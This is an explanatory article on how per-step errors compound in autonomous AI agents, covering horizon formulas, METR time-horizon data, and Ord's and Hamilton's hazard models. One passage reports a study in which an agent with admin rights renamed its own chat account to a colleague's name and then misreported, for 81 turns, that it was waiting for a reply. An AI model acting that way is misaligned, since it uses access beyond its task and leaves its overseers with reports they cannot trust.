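# Per-Step Reliability and the Deployment of Autonomous AI Agents

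## What is the argument that per-step reliability holds back autonomous agents?

AI agents are software systems that take a series of actions towards a goal, such as booking a trip or repairing a computer program, with little or no human input between actions. They run on the same kind of large language model that powers chatbots, which is a program that learns from huge collections of text and generates text in response to a prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents as increasingly common across industries and lists research, software engineering and customer service among their uses.

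A small error rate per action can make an agent almost certain to fail over a long job, because each action is another chance to go wrong. If errors are what keep people from leaving agents alone, the argument goes, then slightly more accurate models could work unsupervised for much longer. Chatbot users also want accuracy, and developers have commercial reasons to supply it. The demand for trustworthy chatbots may therefore mostly benefit autonomous agents and speed up AI development as a whole.

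### The same trip, booked twice

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an AI system that she needs to fly to New York City, leaving on "Friday AM". The system fails to parse the phrase, searches for the wrong date and books the wrong flight. Suppose it takes the day to be Saturday, and she also needs a hotel and wants her host to know when she lands.

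If a chatbot can look up flights but not buy them, it might list Saturday departures for a user who wants to fly on Friday. She notices the error, corrects it, and buys a ticket from the new list herself. She also reads the chatbot's answer about hotels before booking one. The mistake lasts for only one message because she checks each answer before acting on it.

Now she gives the same request to an agent that has access to her airline account, credit card, calendar and email.

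| Step | What the agent does | Correct, given the step before? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Turn the request into search terms | New York, Saturday morning | No |
| 2. Search for flights | Lists Saturday departures | Yes |
| 3. Compare times, baggage rules and reviews | Drops the flights that charge for a bag | Yes |
| 4. Apply discounts | Adds her frequent-flyer number | Yes |
| 5. Choose and pay | Buys a cheap, non-refundable seat | Yes |
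| 6. Book a hotel | Reserves a room from Saturday night | Yes |
| 7. Update the calendar | Enters the Saturday flight | Yes |
| 8. Write to the host | Announces a Saturday arrival | Yes |

She finds out when the confirmation reaches her, or on Thursday evening when she looks at her calendar. By then the wrong day has cost her a fare and a hotel deposit, and her host has made plans around it. Taken individually, seven of the eight steps went well, but each built on the first mistake.

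Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a basic chatbot produces a single output for each query, whereas an agent takes many steps without direct human involvement, so a misused tool or a misreported result affects the rest of the plan. They add that people make mistakes when checking a system's work and get worse at it after relying on automation for a long time, so a traveller who reads every answer closely is somewhat idealized.

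### Terms

An assistant is an AI system that answers or drafts for a person, who reads the result and decides what to do next. An agent chooses and carries out actions itself, using tools such as a web browser or a payment form. The same model can serve as either. It becomes an agent through what the *International AI Safety Report* calls scaffolding, meaning the tools and the code that connects the model to them.

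A step is one decision or action an agent takes, such as a search, a payment or a file edit. The number of steps in a job depends partly on how one chooses to divide it. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) split the repair of a program that sends too many database queries into four subtasks: finding the root cause, writing a fix that reduces the queries, keeping the data intact and passing the tests. They separately estimate how many tool calls a correct solution takes, and one subtask may need several.

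Per-step accuracy, written *p*, is the probability that a single step is correct, and the per-step error rate is 1 − *p*. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which also uses an agent choosing a flight as its motivating example, counts a step as correct if it properly updates the state left by the previous step, even if that state was already wrong. The right-hand column of the table follows this definition, so it can show seven correct steps even though the resulting trip is useless. The paper also uses a stricter measure for the whole job, task accuracy, which counts only runs with no mistake at any step.

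Capability is whether a system can do a task at all, and reliability is how consistently it does the task over repeated runs. The two can differ widely. Khanal and colleagues cite a result from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o had a 61% chance of completing a retail task in one attempt but only a 25% chance of completing it in all eight attempts. Rabanser and colleagues define reliability more broadly. Besides consistency, they count whether a system withstands faults and reworded instructions, whether its stated confidence predicts its success, and how much harm its failures do.

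Per-step accuracy affects reliability in the narrower sense of consistency across repeated attempts. An agent with some chance of error at every step may book a trip correctly once and fail at the identical trip the next time.

Autonomy is how long, and over what kind of action, a person lets an agent work without checking it. Because it is a permission, it can grow while the agent stays the same. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) likewise treats an agent's authority as granted by a delegator, and warns that the word "autonomy" is often used for three different improvements: a better choice of actions, access to more tools, and stronger arrangements for verifying, containing and recovering from what the agent does. For example, giving the booking agent a credit card adds a tool but doesn't make it better at reading dates.

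Differential development is the policy of advancing protective or human-assisting technology ahead of riskier technology. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues propose it as a principle for governments and research funders, who can lower risk by influencing the order in which technologies arrive. They list AI among the fields where the approach looks promising. General acceleration speeds up all AI progress without favoring safety or human-assisting uses. The argument below is that funding more reliable assistants amounts to general acceleration, although it looks at first like differential development.

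### The seven claims

1. Errors multiply over a sequence. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and nothing repairs a mistake, the chance that *t* steps in a row all succeed is *p* raised to the power *t*. At 90% accuracy per step, the eight-step trip comes out right about 43% of the time. Sinha and colleagues derive the formula from two simplifying assumptions (the same independent chance of success at every step, and no self-correction) which they liken to those in a 2023 argument by the computer scientist Yann LeCun. The technology news site VentureBeat applies the same arithmetic to company workflows, in which a request may pass through planning, several tool calls, validation and formatting before anyone sees a result.

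2. Small gains in per-step accuracy therefore lengthen feasible runs sharply. At 99% per step the same trip succeeds about 92% of the time. Sinha and colleagues use the term horizon length for the number of steps a model can complete at a stated success rate, and on their formula it climbs ever more steeply as *p* approaches 1. Engineers often talk here of "nines", where 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. In a 2024 interview, Patel, in *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think*, heard from Douglas, who had worked on Google's Gemini models, that a modest improvement from the next increase in model size might supply the missing nine, and that working agents could therefore appear rather suddenly. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom VentureBeat quotes, stresses the effort instead: each further nine takes as much work as the one before.

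3. Unreliability is what limits unsupervised deployment. Patel had suggested to Douglas that agents had not taken off because models could not keep at a task for hours or weeks. Douglas disagreed and blamed the nines. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a plain-language post about their research, expect reliability to remain a barrier to deployment unless developers work on it separately from accuracy. In their view, unpredictable failures stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. Narayanan made a related point to the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, where they discussed agents for shopping and wedding planning: he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone could solve reliability. Douglas himself has moved. By 2025, as Patel, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, records, he thought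 his earlier diagnosis probably wrong and pointed to missing context and to loosely defined tasks that require a lot of discovery. Bricken, in the same conversation, stood by the nines.

4. Assistant users demand reliability, and developers respond. For the demand, Rabanser and colleagues cite a global study of over 80,000 people by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Unreliability, including the work of checking for it, was the concern about AI that people raised most often. For the response, they report that recent models state their confidence more accurately and break the rules of a task less often. They take this as a hint that developers have trained for those qualities, though they cannot confirm it because the companies keep their training methods private.

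5. The reliability they get carries over to agents. The reason is the shared model underneath. Chrysos, Li and colleagues, in *Agentic AI in the Wild*, the outline of a research workshop, link the dependability of agents that book travel and manage workflows to hallucination, the tendency of today's models to produce output that is false or detached from reality. They regard the problem as worse in agents than in systems that only generate text. If a developer trains a model to hallucinate less for the sake of its chat users, the agents that run on that model should hallucinate less as well.

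6. The gain goes mainly to autonomous use. Rabanser and colleagues supply the premise. A person who reviews output acts as a "reliability backstop", which has allowed coding assistants to spread widely despite their mistakes, while an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable when it works alone. In the post they describe this as a reliability "discount" for tools that a person supervises. The inference is that going from 90% to 99.9% saves an assistant's user some checking, whereas it takes an agent from unusable to usable. Rabanser and colleagues stop short of that inference. They compare how much reliability each use requires, and the claim turns the comparison into a forecast about who profits.

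7. More autonomy speeds up AI development in general. Agents that can work alone on software and research can also work on building the next AI systems. Money is another channel. Sinha and colleagues suggest that if the length of the tasks a model can complete indicates its economic value, continued investment in computing power might be worth the cost even when scores on short tests barely move. Rabanser and colleagues, for their part, are confident that systematic evaluation of reliability will accelerate model development, since developers must understand where agents fail before they can build more capable ones.

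### Why the argument matters

Many people who worry about autonomous AI would like to see more AI that helps people make decisions. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025), a position paper, criticises an "autonomy-first" mindset that treats less human involvement as progress in itself, and argues that it is premature to put fully autonomous agents into complex real-world settings. The market seems to offer some help to people who hold this view, because customers want assistants they can trust, companies compete to provide them, and each improvement makes these assistants more attractive.

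The seven claims undercut that hope, though they are consistent with the assistants getting better. If the claims hold, a foundation that funds work on hallucination to favour human-assisting AI would also be paying for longer unsupervised runs. A regulator who sets accuracy standards for chatbots would be in a similar position. Rabanser and colleagues raise a related worry that companies could use their measurements to justify premature deployment. They also point out that an agent can score well on reliability while pursuing goals at odds with what its user wants.

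The hope could be justified even if some of the seven claims are true. If errors multiply as in the formula, but companies supervise agents mainly because of legal liability or because the agents lack background knowledge, more accurate steps would do little to remove the supervisor. If what chat users want, such as true statements and honest doubt, differs from what it takes to choose the right action forty times in a row, much of the improvement would help assistants rather than agents. The forecast about who profits could also be wrong even if the other claims are true, since people might use a more dependable system more often as a helper and still make the final decisions themselves.

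## How much further can an agent go when each step becomes slightly more accurate?

If every step has the same independent chance of failure, the number of steps an agent can complete at a given success rate is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate per step. Halving the error rate lets it go about twice as far, and cutting it to a tenth lets it go about ten times as far. The algebra is undisputed, but people disagree about which actions count as steps and which mistakes make the whole task fail.

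### From accuracy to horizon

An agent with per-step accuracy *p* gets *n* steps in a row right with probability *pⁿ*. To find its horizon length, *H*, at a required success rate *s*, Sinha and colleagues set *p* to the power *H* equal to *s* and take natural logarithms of both sides:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

If a user accepts a 50% chance of success, an agent that is 99% accurate per step can take about 69 steps (ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 = −0.693 / −0.01005).

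Like *pⁿ*, the formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step, and never repaired. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for illustration, and step accuracy changes over a run in their own experiments.

| Per-step accuracy | Errors per 10,000 steps | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 7 steps | less than one step |
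| 95% | 500 | 14 steps | less than one step |
| 99% | 100 | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 10 | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 1 | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

The last column matters most to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. An agent that gets 999 steps in 1,000 right has an even chance of finishing a 693-step job, but for a 99% chance of success the job can be only ten steps long. The 50% horizon is always about 69 times the 99% horizon, because *p* cancels out when one is divided by the other. A horizon at 50% success, the level Sinha and colleagues use by default, is therefore a poor guide to how long an agent should run unsupervised. To get the eight-step trip to New York right 99 times in 100, the agent would need about 99.87% accuracy at each step, or one error in 800 steps.

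Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) note in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that a system with a 1% error rate can expect to fail after only 100 steps. That figure is the average number of steps to the first error, and a minority of unusually long runs pulls it up. The median is lower, with half of all runs failing by step 69. About 37% get through step 100.

### Counting errors instead of correct answers

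When *p* is close to 1, ln(*p*) is almost exactly minus the error rate, so the formula simplifies:

*H* ≈ ln(1/*s*) / (1 − *p*)

The numerator depends only on the success rate the user demands. It is about 0.69 for 50% success and about 0.01 for 99%. An agent therefore has at least an even chance of success as long as the expected number of errors in the run stays below about 0.7. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.5% moves the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 138. The approximation is a little rough at lower accuracies, but halving the error rate still roughly doubles the horizon, from 7 steps at 90% accuracy to 14 at 95%.

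Raising per-step accuracy from 90% to 99% makes an agent's horizon roughly ten times longer, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.9%, because each change eliminates nine in ten errors. The first gain is nine percentage points and the second is only 0.9, so the second can look negligible. Meyerson and colleagues remark that researchers might consider a benchmark solved at 99%. Yet over 1,000 steps, going from 99% to 99.9% reduces the number of mistakes from ten to one on average.

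Sinha and colleagues also calculate how many extra steps an agent gains from the same increase in per-step accuracy, *p*, at different starting points. Close to perfect accuracy, the number of extra steps grows with the square of 1/(1 − *p*). For example, raising accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point increases the number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing without error. The increase is less than a tenth of a step for an agent that starts at 90%, about eight steps at 99%, and nearly 350 at 99.8%.

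Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the horizon, from 3 steps to about 7 when accuracy starts at 80%, and from 693 to about 1,386 when it starts at 99.9%. The horizon has been described as growing sharply once accuracy passes about 80%, and its curve does seem to bend upward around there when plotted against accuracy, but the formula contains no threshold. The horizon is also not an exponential function of accuracy, although the word "exponential" often turns up in this discussion. It grows tenfold with each additional nine, such as from 99% to 99.9%, which raises the question of what it takes to achieve each one.

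If each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, as Karpathy's rule of thumb holds, then each equal amount of effort multiplies the horizon by ten, and it makes sense to say that small gains have large effects. If each nine instead costs ten times as much as the one before, the horizon grows only in proportion to spending. If costs rise faster than that, each additional step of unsupervised work costs developers more than the last.

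The same arithmetic can therefore sound like good or bad news. Sinha and colleagues present it as a reason why investing in larger models may be worthwhile. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the commenter Razied, who regards halving the error rate as a "truly outstanding feat" that "merely doubles" the length of text a model can write coherently. Neither reading follows from the formula, which leaves out the effort needed to reduce errors. It is safe to claim that an accuracy gain that is small in percentage points greatly lengthens an agent's runs, but claiming that a small effort does so requires evidence about how hard the gain is to achieve.

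### Shrinking gains and a steadily doubling horizon

Scores on short tests cannot exceed 100%, so progress on them has to slow as models approach that limit. Sinha and colleagues use their formula (Proposition 1) to show that this slowdown is compatible with a horizon that keeps doubling. If the 50% horizon starts at one step and doubles *t* times, it reaches 2^*t* steps, which requires a per-step accuracy of 2^(−1/2^*t*). The first few doublings look like this:

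| Horizon at 50% success | Per-step accuracy needed | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 50.0% | |
| 2 steps | 70.7% | 20.7 points |
| 4 steps | 84.1% | 13.4 points |
| 8 steps | 91.7% | 7.6 points |
| 16 steps | 95.8% | 4.1 points |
| 32 steps | 97.9% | 2.1 points |
| 64 steps | 98.9% | 1.1 points |
| 128 steps | 99.5% | 0.5 points |

On a test of 200 single-step questions, the accuracy in the last row gives one more correct answer than the accuracy in the row above it, a difference a researcher could easily attribute to chance. The same improvement would let an agent go twice as far on long jobs. The gain in correct answers shrinks from row to row, but the error rate keeps falling by about half in each of the later rows.

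Sinha and colleagues connect this with a measurement by METR, a research organization that rates AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can finish. METR found that the length of task that leading systems complete half the time had doubled about every seven months, a pace that has since quickened. METR measures length by how long a task takes skilled people, while the formula counts an agent's steps, so the connection also assumes that an hour of human work corresponds to a fairly constant number of steps with a fairly constant risk of failure. The philosopher Toby Ord's half-life model similarly applies a constant risk of failure to each minute of human task time.

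Even granting that, the proposition shows only that the two trends can coexist. Halving the error rate every seven months would produce METR's trend, but agents might also produce it by making as many mistakes as before and learning to recover from them, or by acquiring entirely new skills.

### The same task in ten steps or a thousand

The formula takes the number of steps as given, but an agent's run has no natural divisions. Suppose a manager divides a task into ten steps and an agent is 99% accurate on each, so it succeeds about 90% of the time. A second manager divides the same task into 1,000 steps, keeps the 99% figure, and calculates a success rate of about one in 23,000. The agent and the task are the same, so at least one of these calculations is wrong.

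The mistake is to apply the 99% to the small steps. Each of the ten large steps contains a hundred small ones, so if the agent gets a large step right 99% of the time without repairing errors along the way, it must get each small step right about 99.99% of the time. Using that figure, the second manager also gets 90%. The horizons match too, because 69 large steps and about 6,900 small ones are the same amount of work.

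Per-step accuracy depends on both the agent and how its work is divided into steps. If a model is "99% accurate", we can't tell how long it can work alone until we know what it was 99% accurate at. Suppose we estimate its chance of finishing an office task by raising its score on whole test questions to the power of the number of mouse clicks in the task. The estimate will be far too pessimistic. It will be too optimistic if we measure accuracy on single clicks but count only the main stages of the task.

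Dividing work into smaller steps can also change how well a model does it. Meyerson and colleagues study the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each move is one step, and the shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. An agent that gets 99.9% of moves right would finish the ten-disk puzzle without error about 36% of the time and would have practically no chance at twenty disks. To have an even chance at twenty, it would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves.

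Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of the model, with only the information needed for that move, so that earlier output couldn't confuse it. This, together with repeated votes on each move, got them through all the moves for twenty disks. They acknowledge the objection that a thousand separate calls create a thousand places to fail. By the formula, cutting each step into a hundred pieces helps only if the error rate per piece is less than a hundredth of the rate for the whole step. Whether it is depends on the model and the task. Sinha and colleagues found no consistent pattern across model families when they grouped a fixed number of operations into fewer or more turns, and Meyerson and colleagues leave how best to divide a task as an open problem.

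### A thousand steps of which ten matter

The formula also assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail. Many mistakes are harmless. For example, an agent may open the wrong folder, see that the file isn't there and open another. Suppose only ten steps in a 1,000-step task are critical, and errors in the other 990 do no damage. If the agent is 99% accurate at every step, its chance of success is 0.99 to the power 10, or about 90%. The formula gives 0.004% when applied to all 1,000 steps.

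The critical steps may also be the hard ones. If the agent is 99% accurate on routine steps but only 90% accurate on the ten critical ones, it averages about eleven errors per run and succeeds 35% of the time.

- A new model raises routine accuracy to 99.9% and leaves the critical steps as they were. Errors per run fall from about eleven to two. The success rate stays at 35%.
- A different model raises accuracy on the ten critical steps from 90% to 99% and changes nothing else. Errors per run fall only from about eleven to ten. The success rate rises from 35% to 90%.

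Average per-step accuracy rose by almost a percentage point in the first case and by less than a tenth of a point in the second, so a developer who tracked the average would prefer the wrong model. Better accuracy in general lets an agent work unsupervised for longer only to the extent that it improves the steps the job depends on, and people don't always know in advance which steps those are. In the New York trip, for example, reading "Friday" as a date would have looked like a routine step.

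*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of this kind. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it used the user administration page to change the name on its own account to "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions over 22 minutes, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. Wang and colleagues identify these two as the ones that matter and conclude that no single step count defines a long task.

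The number of steps also depends on errors, because an agent that fails and tries again can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty. In the formula, *n* is a fixed property of the task and *p* is a property of the agent. In a record of a real run, however, a large *n* may mean that the task was long or that the agent kept making mistakes.

### From Lusser's law to "doomed" language models

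Engineers used this arithmetic long before anyone applied it to software agents. Under Lusser's law, named after the engineer Robert Lusser, the reliability of a system whose parts must all work is the product of the parts' reliabilities, provided that they fail independently. If a machine needs two parts, and one works 95% of the time and the other 80%, the machine will work 76% of the time, less often than the weaker part alone. Lusser's colleague Erich Pieruschka pointed out that when all *N* parts are equally reliable, the system's reliability is that of one part raised to the power *N*, the same expression as *pⁿ*.

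The law applies to parts in series, not to machines with spares. Hardware engineers can also usually measure how often a part fails on a test bench. The law is harder to apply to steps taken by a language model, because the model may detect its own mistakes and its error rate may depend on everything it has done so far.

Yann LeCun used the same product to argue against autoregressive language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and base each new token on the text so far. His slides for *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, a debate held by the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness in March 2023, included one headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". LeCun (2024) repeated the argument in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at the University of Washington. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the text outside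 the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)*ⁿ*. He concluded that the process "diverges exponentially" and is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land reported in *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* that he still held this view in September 2025.

LeCun and Sinha and colleagues use the same equation differently. LeCun holds the error rate fixed and lets the text grow, so the chance of success falls toward zero. Sinha and colleagues hold the chance of success at 50% and let the error rate fall, so the feasible length grows. An agent only has to finish a job of finite size, and for any such job there is an error rate low enough to make success likely. The equation justifies the word "doomed" only if developers can't reduce the error rate enough for the jobs people care about.

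Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and applies it to specific error rates. With a 1% error rate per token, a text of about 70 tokens has an even chance of being fully correct. With a 0.1% rate, that length rises to about 700 tokens. At the ratio in LeCun's slides, about seven and a half words per ten tokens, 70 tokens is roughly fifty words. A chatbot that regularly writes correct answers of several hundred words must therefore either have a rate of fatal errors far below 1% per token or recover from some of its mistakes.

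In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter dismissed LeCun's argument because a model that writes out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer and then correct it, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer. Another replied that a separate worry remained, because a model learns from text that people wrote, and the longer it continues from its own output, the further it strays from anything it saw in training. The original poster answered that any particular long text is improbable, and that it matters only whether each continuation makes sense. The second commenter later said that "LLMs are doomed" was a stronger statement than they now believed.

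Much of this disagreement comes from an ambiguity in *e*. On LeCun's slide, *e* is the chance of leaving the set of correct answers. A text that makes a false statement and then corrects it may still end as a correct answer, and so never have left the set. Under that reading the equation holds, but *e* covers only mistakes that can't be undone, and one can't estimate it by counting the mistakes in a model's output. If *e* covers every visible mistake, it is easy to measure, but the equation then underestimates the chance of success of any model that corrects itself.

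*e* may not be constant either. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence between errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model might correct itself or gravitate towards the truth because of its training data. A commenter on LessWrong expected different abilities to break down at different lengths. The commenter suggested that grammar might never break down, because the internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct text, from which a model can learn to recover. Scientific papers would be harder, because their writers seldom leave their corrections visible.

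Miranda proposes to settle the question with data from models paired with a strict checker, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The data would show how often the system succeeds at each length and which of two curves fits better. If errors occur independently at a constant rate and are permanent, the success rate halves at equal intervals of length. If the system can go off track but has some chance of recovering at each step, the share of runs on track falls at first and then levels off.

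## Do agents' errors build up the way the formula says?

Agents' errors build up only roughly as the formula predicts. The formula assumes a constant error rate, which makes success fall steeply as tasks get longer. Compared with the formula, agents' measured success falls more gently on long tasks, but agents also fail more often on short ones. In several experiments that followed single runs, however, mistakes became more frequent as the run went on, mainly in models that answer without first reasoning in writing.

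### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains how METR calculates an agent's time horizon, the length of human work that the agent completes at a stated success rate. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' completion times as the task's length. It then runs an AI agent six times on every task and fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the agent's success rate against task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

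The horizon measures difficulty in hours of human work, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. It usually finishes several times faster than a person would. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem. The *pⁿ* formula fits the batch of maths problems almost literally, but METR leaves such batches out, so there was no guarantee that the formula would fit the remaining tasks.

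### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that it fitted surprisingly well. He borrowed the idea of a hazard rate from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last. The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next moment, given no failure so far. If it stays constant, success decays the way a radioactive sample does, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Writing *T*₅₀ for that horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

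*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

This is *pⁿ* with minutes of human work in place of steps, so there is no need to decide what counts as a step. An hour-long task carries the same risk whether one treats it as a single block or as six ten-minute blocks.

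As with steps, the horizon at any other success rate is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon: about a third (0.32) for 80% success, 1/70 for 99% and 1/700 for 99.9%. (Ord's paper prints 1/70 for 99.9% as well, evidently by mistake, because its next line has each further nine dividing the horizon by ten.)

Ord could check one of these ratios against METR's data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. He judged that close enough to a third, given the noise. The exponential curve also fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord inferred that long tasks probably consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

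The people METR had tested did not fit a constant hazard. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them success rates of 25% at three hours, 6% at six and 0.4% at twelve. Their actual rate at twelve hours was still above 20%. Ord noticed the discrepancy but understated it. His paper gives 12.5% at six hours and 6.25% at twelve because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, whereas his own rule squares it. He suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also noted that the human curve pools people of different ability, which would flatten it even if each person had a constant hazard.

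### Hamilton's refit and Ord's retraction

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, a standard tool of survival analysis that allows the hazard to change:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*)

The scale, *λ*, stretches or shrinks the whole curve. The shape, *k*, determines how the hazard changes over time. At *k* = 1 the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential. Above 1 the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. Below 1 it falls, so something that has already lasted a while will probably last a while longer.

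Every model had a *k* below 1. Hamilton estimates *k* at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Better models had larger values of *λ*, but he found no link between a model's size and its *k*. He warns that the estimates rest on little data, particularly for older models that failed almost at once.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. He describes the models as clustering around 0.6. The better fit alone would not have changed his mind, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

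Under the Weibull curve, the horizon at success rate *s* is the 50% horizon multiplied by (ln(1/*s*)/ln 2)^(1/*k*). Applied to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the two models give very different answers:

| Success rate demanded | Horizon, constant hazard | Horizon, Weibull with *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
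| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second |

With *k* at 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range, the 99% horizon would be nearly nine minutes, so most of the difference depends on a parameter that nobody has measured precisely. On tasks longer than the 50% horizon, the Weibull curve predicts a higher chance of success than constant hazard does. At 32 hours, it predicts 35%, compared with 25% under constant hazard.

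With *k* = 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, the Weibull curve gives people a 22% chance of success on twelve-hour tasks, which agrees with METR's result. But it also implies that skilled people reach 99% success only on tasks shorter than a tenth of a second, which is not believable. The 50 seconds in the table is also somewhat suspect, because both figures extend a curve far below the task lengths where most of the data lie.

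METR's logistic curve fits about as well as the Weibull. Hamilton found that the Weibull fit better for seven language models and the logistic for seven, with the logistic slightly better overall. The two curves are nearly identical in the middle, but Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth of the logistic's. He concludes that 99% horizons, which much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. METR says it doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

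Under the revision, a given gain in reliability goes with a larger gain in horizon. If the hazard is constant, halving an agent's failure rate on a short task goes with a doubling of its horizon. With *k* = 0.6, it goes with a horizon about 3.2 times as long. This supports the claim that small gains in accuracy greatly lengthen runs. But the same relation is discouraging for reliability, because cutting the failure rate on a given short task to a tenth would require the horizon to grow about 46-fold. That is five and a half doublings, compared with a little over three under constant hazard. As horizons grow, high reliability therefore arrives more slowly than Ord's first model implied.

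### Horizons in 2026

One can repeat Ord's check on the 80% horizon with more recent models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces values from METR's data file as of October 2026. The last two columns apply the formulas above to each model's 50% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon (METR) | 80% horizon, constant hazard | 80% horizon, Weibull with *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 95 minutes | 44 minutes |
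| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 114 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 232 minutes | 109 minutes |

The constant-hazard figure is too optimistic for all three models. The Weibull figure comes close for the first two but is too optimistic for Opus 4.6. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is more than double that of Opus 4.5, but its 80% horizon is less than 50% longer. The 50% horizon therefore overstates the progress between those two models for someone who needs an agent to succeed 80% of the time.

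The uncertainty is large, though. METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, doesn't take METR's 12-hour estimate literally. The suite contains few very long tasks, METR often had to guess how long people would need for those, and the best models now solve nearly everything in it. Since May 2026, METR's page has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a larger suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

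METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models did worse where the work called for judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a work week and that task length is doubling every 3.6 months. If that week is a 40-hour horizon at 50% success, the 99% horizon would be about 35 minutes under constant hazard and two minutes under the Weibull.

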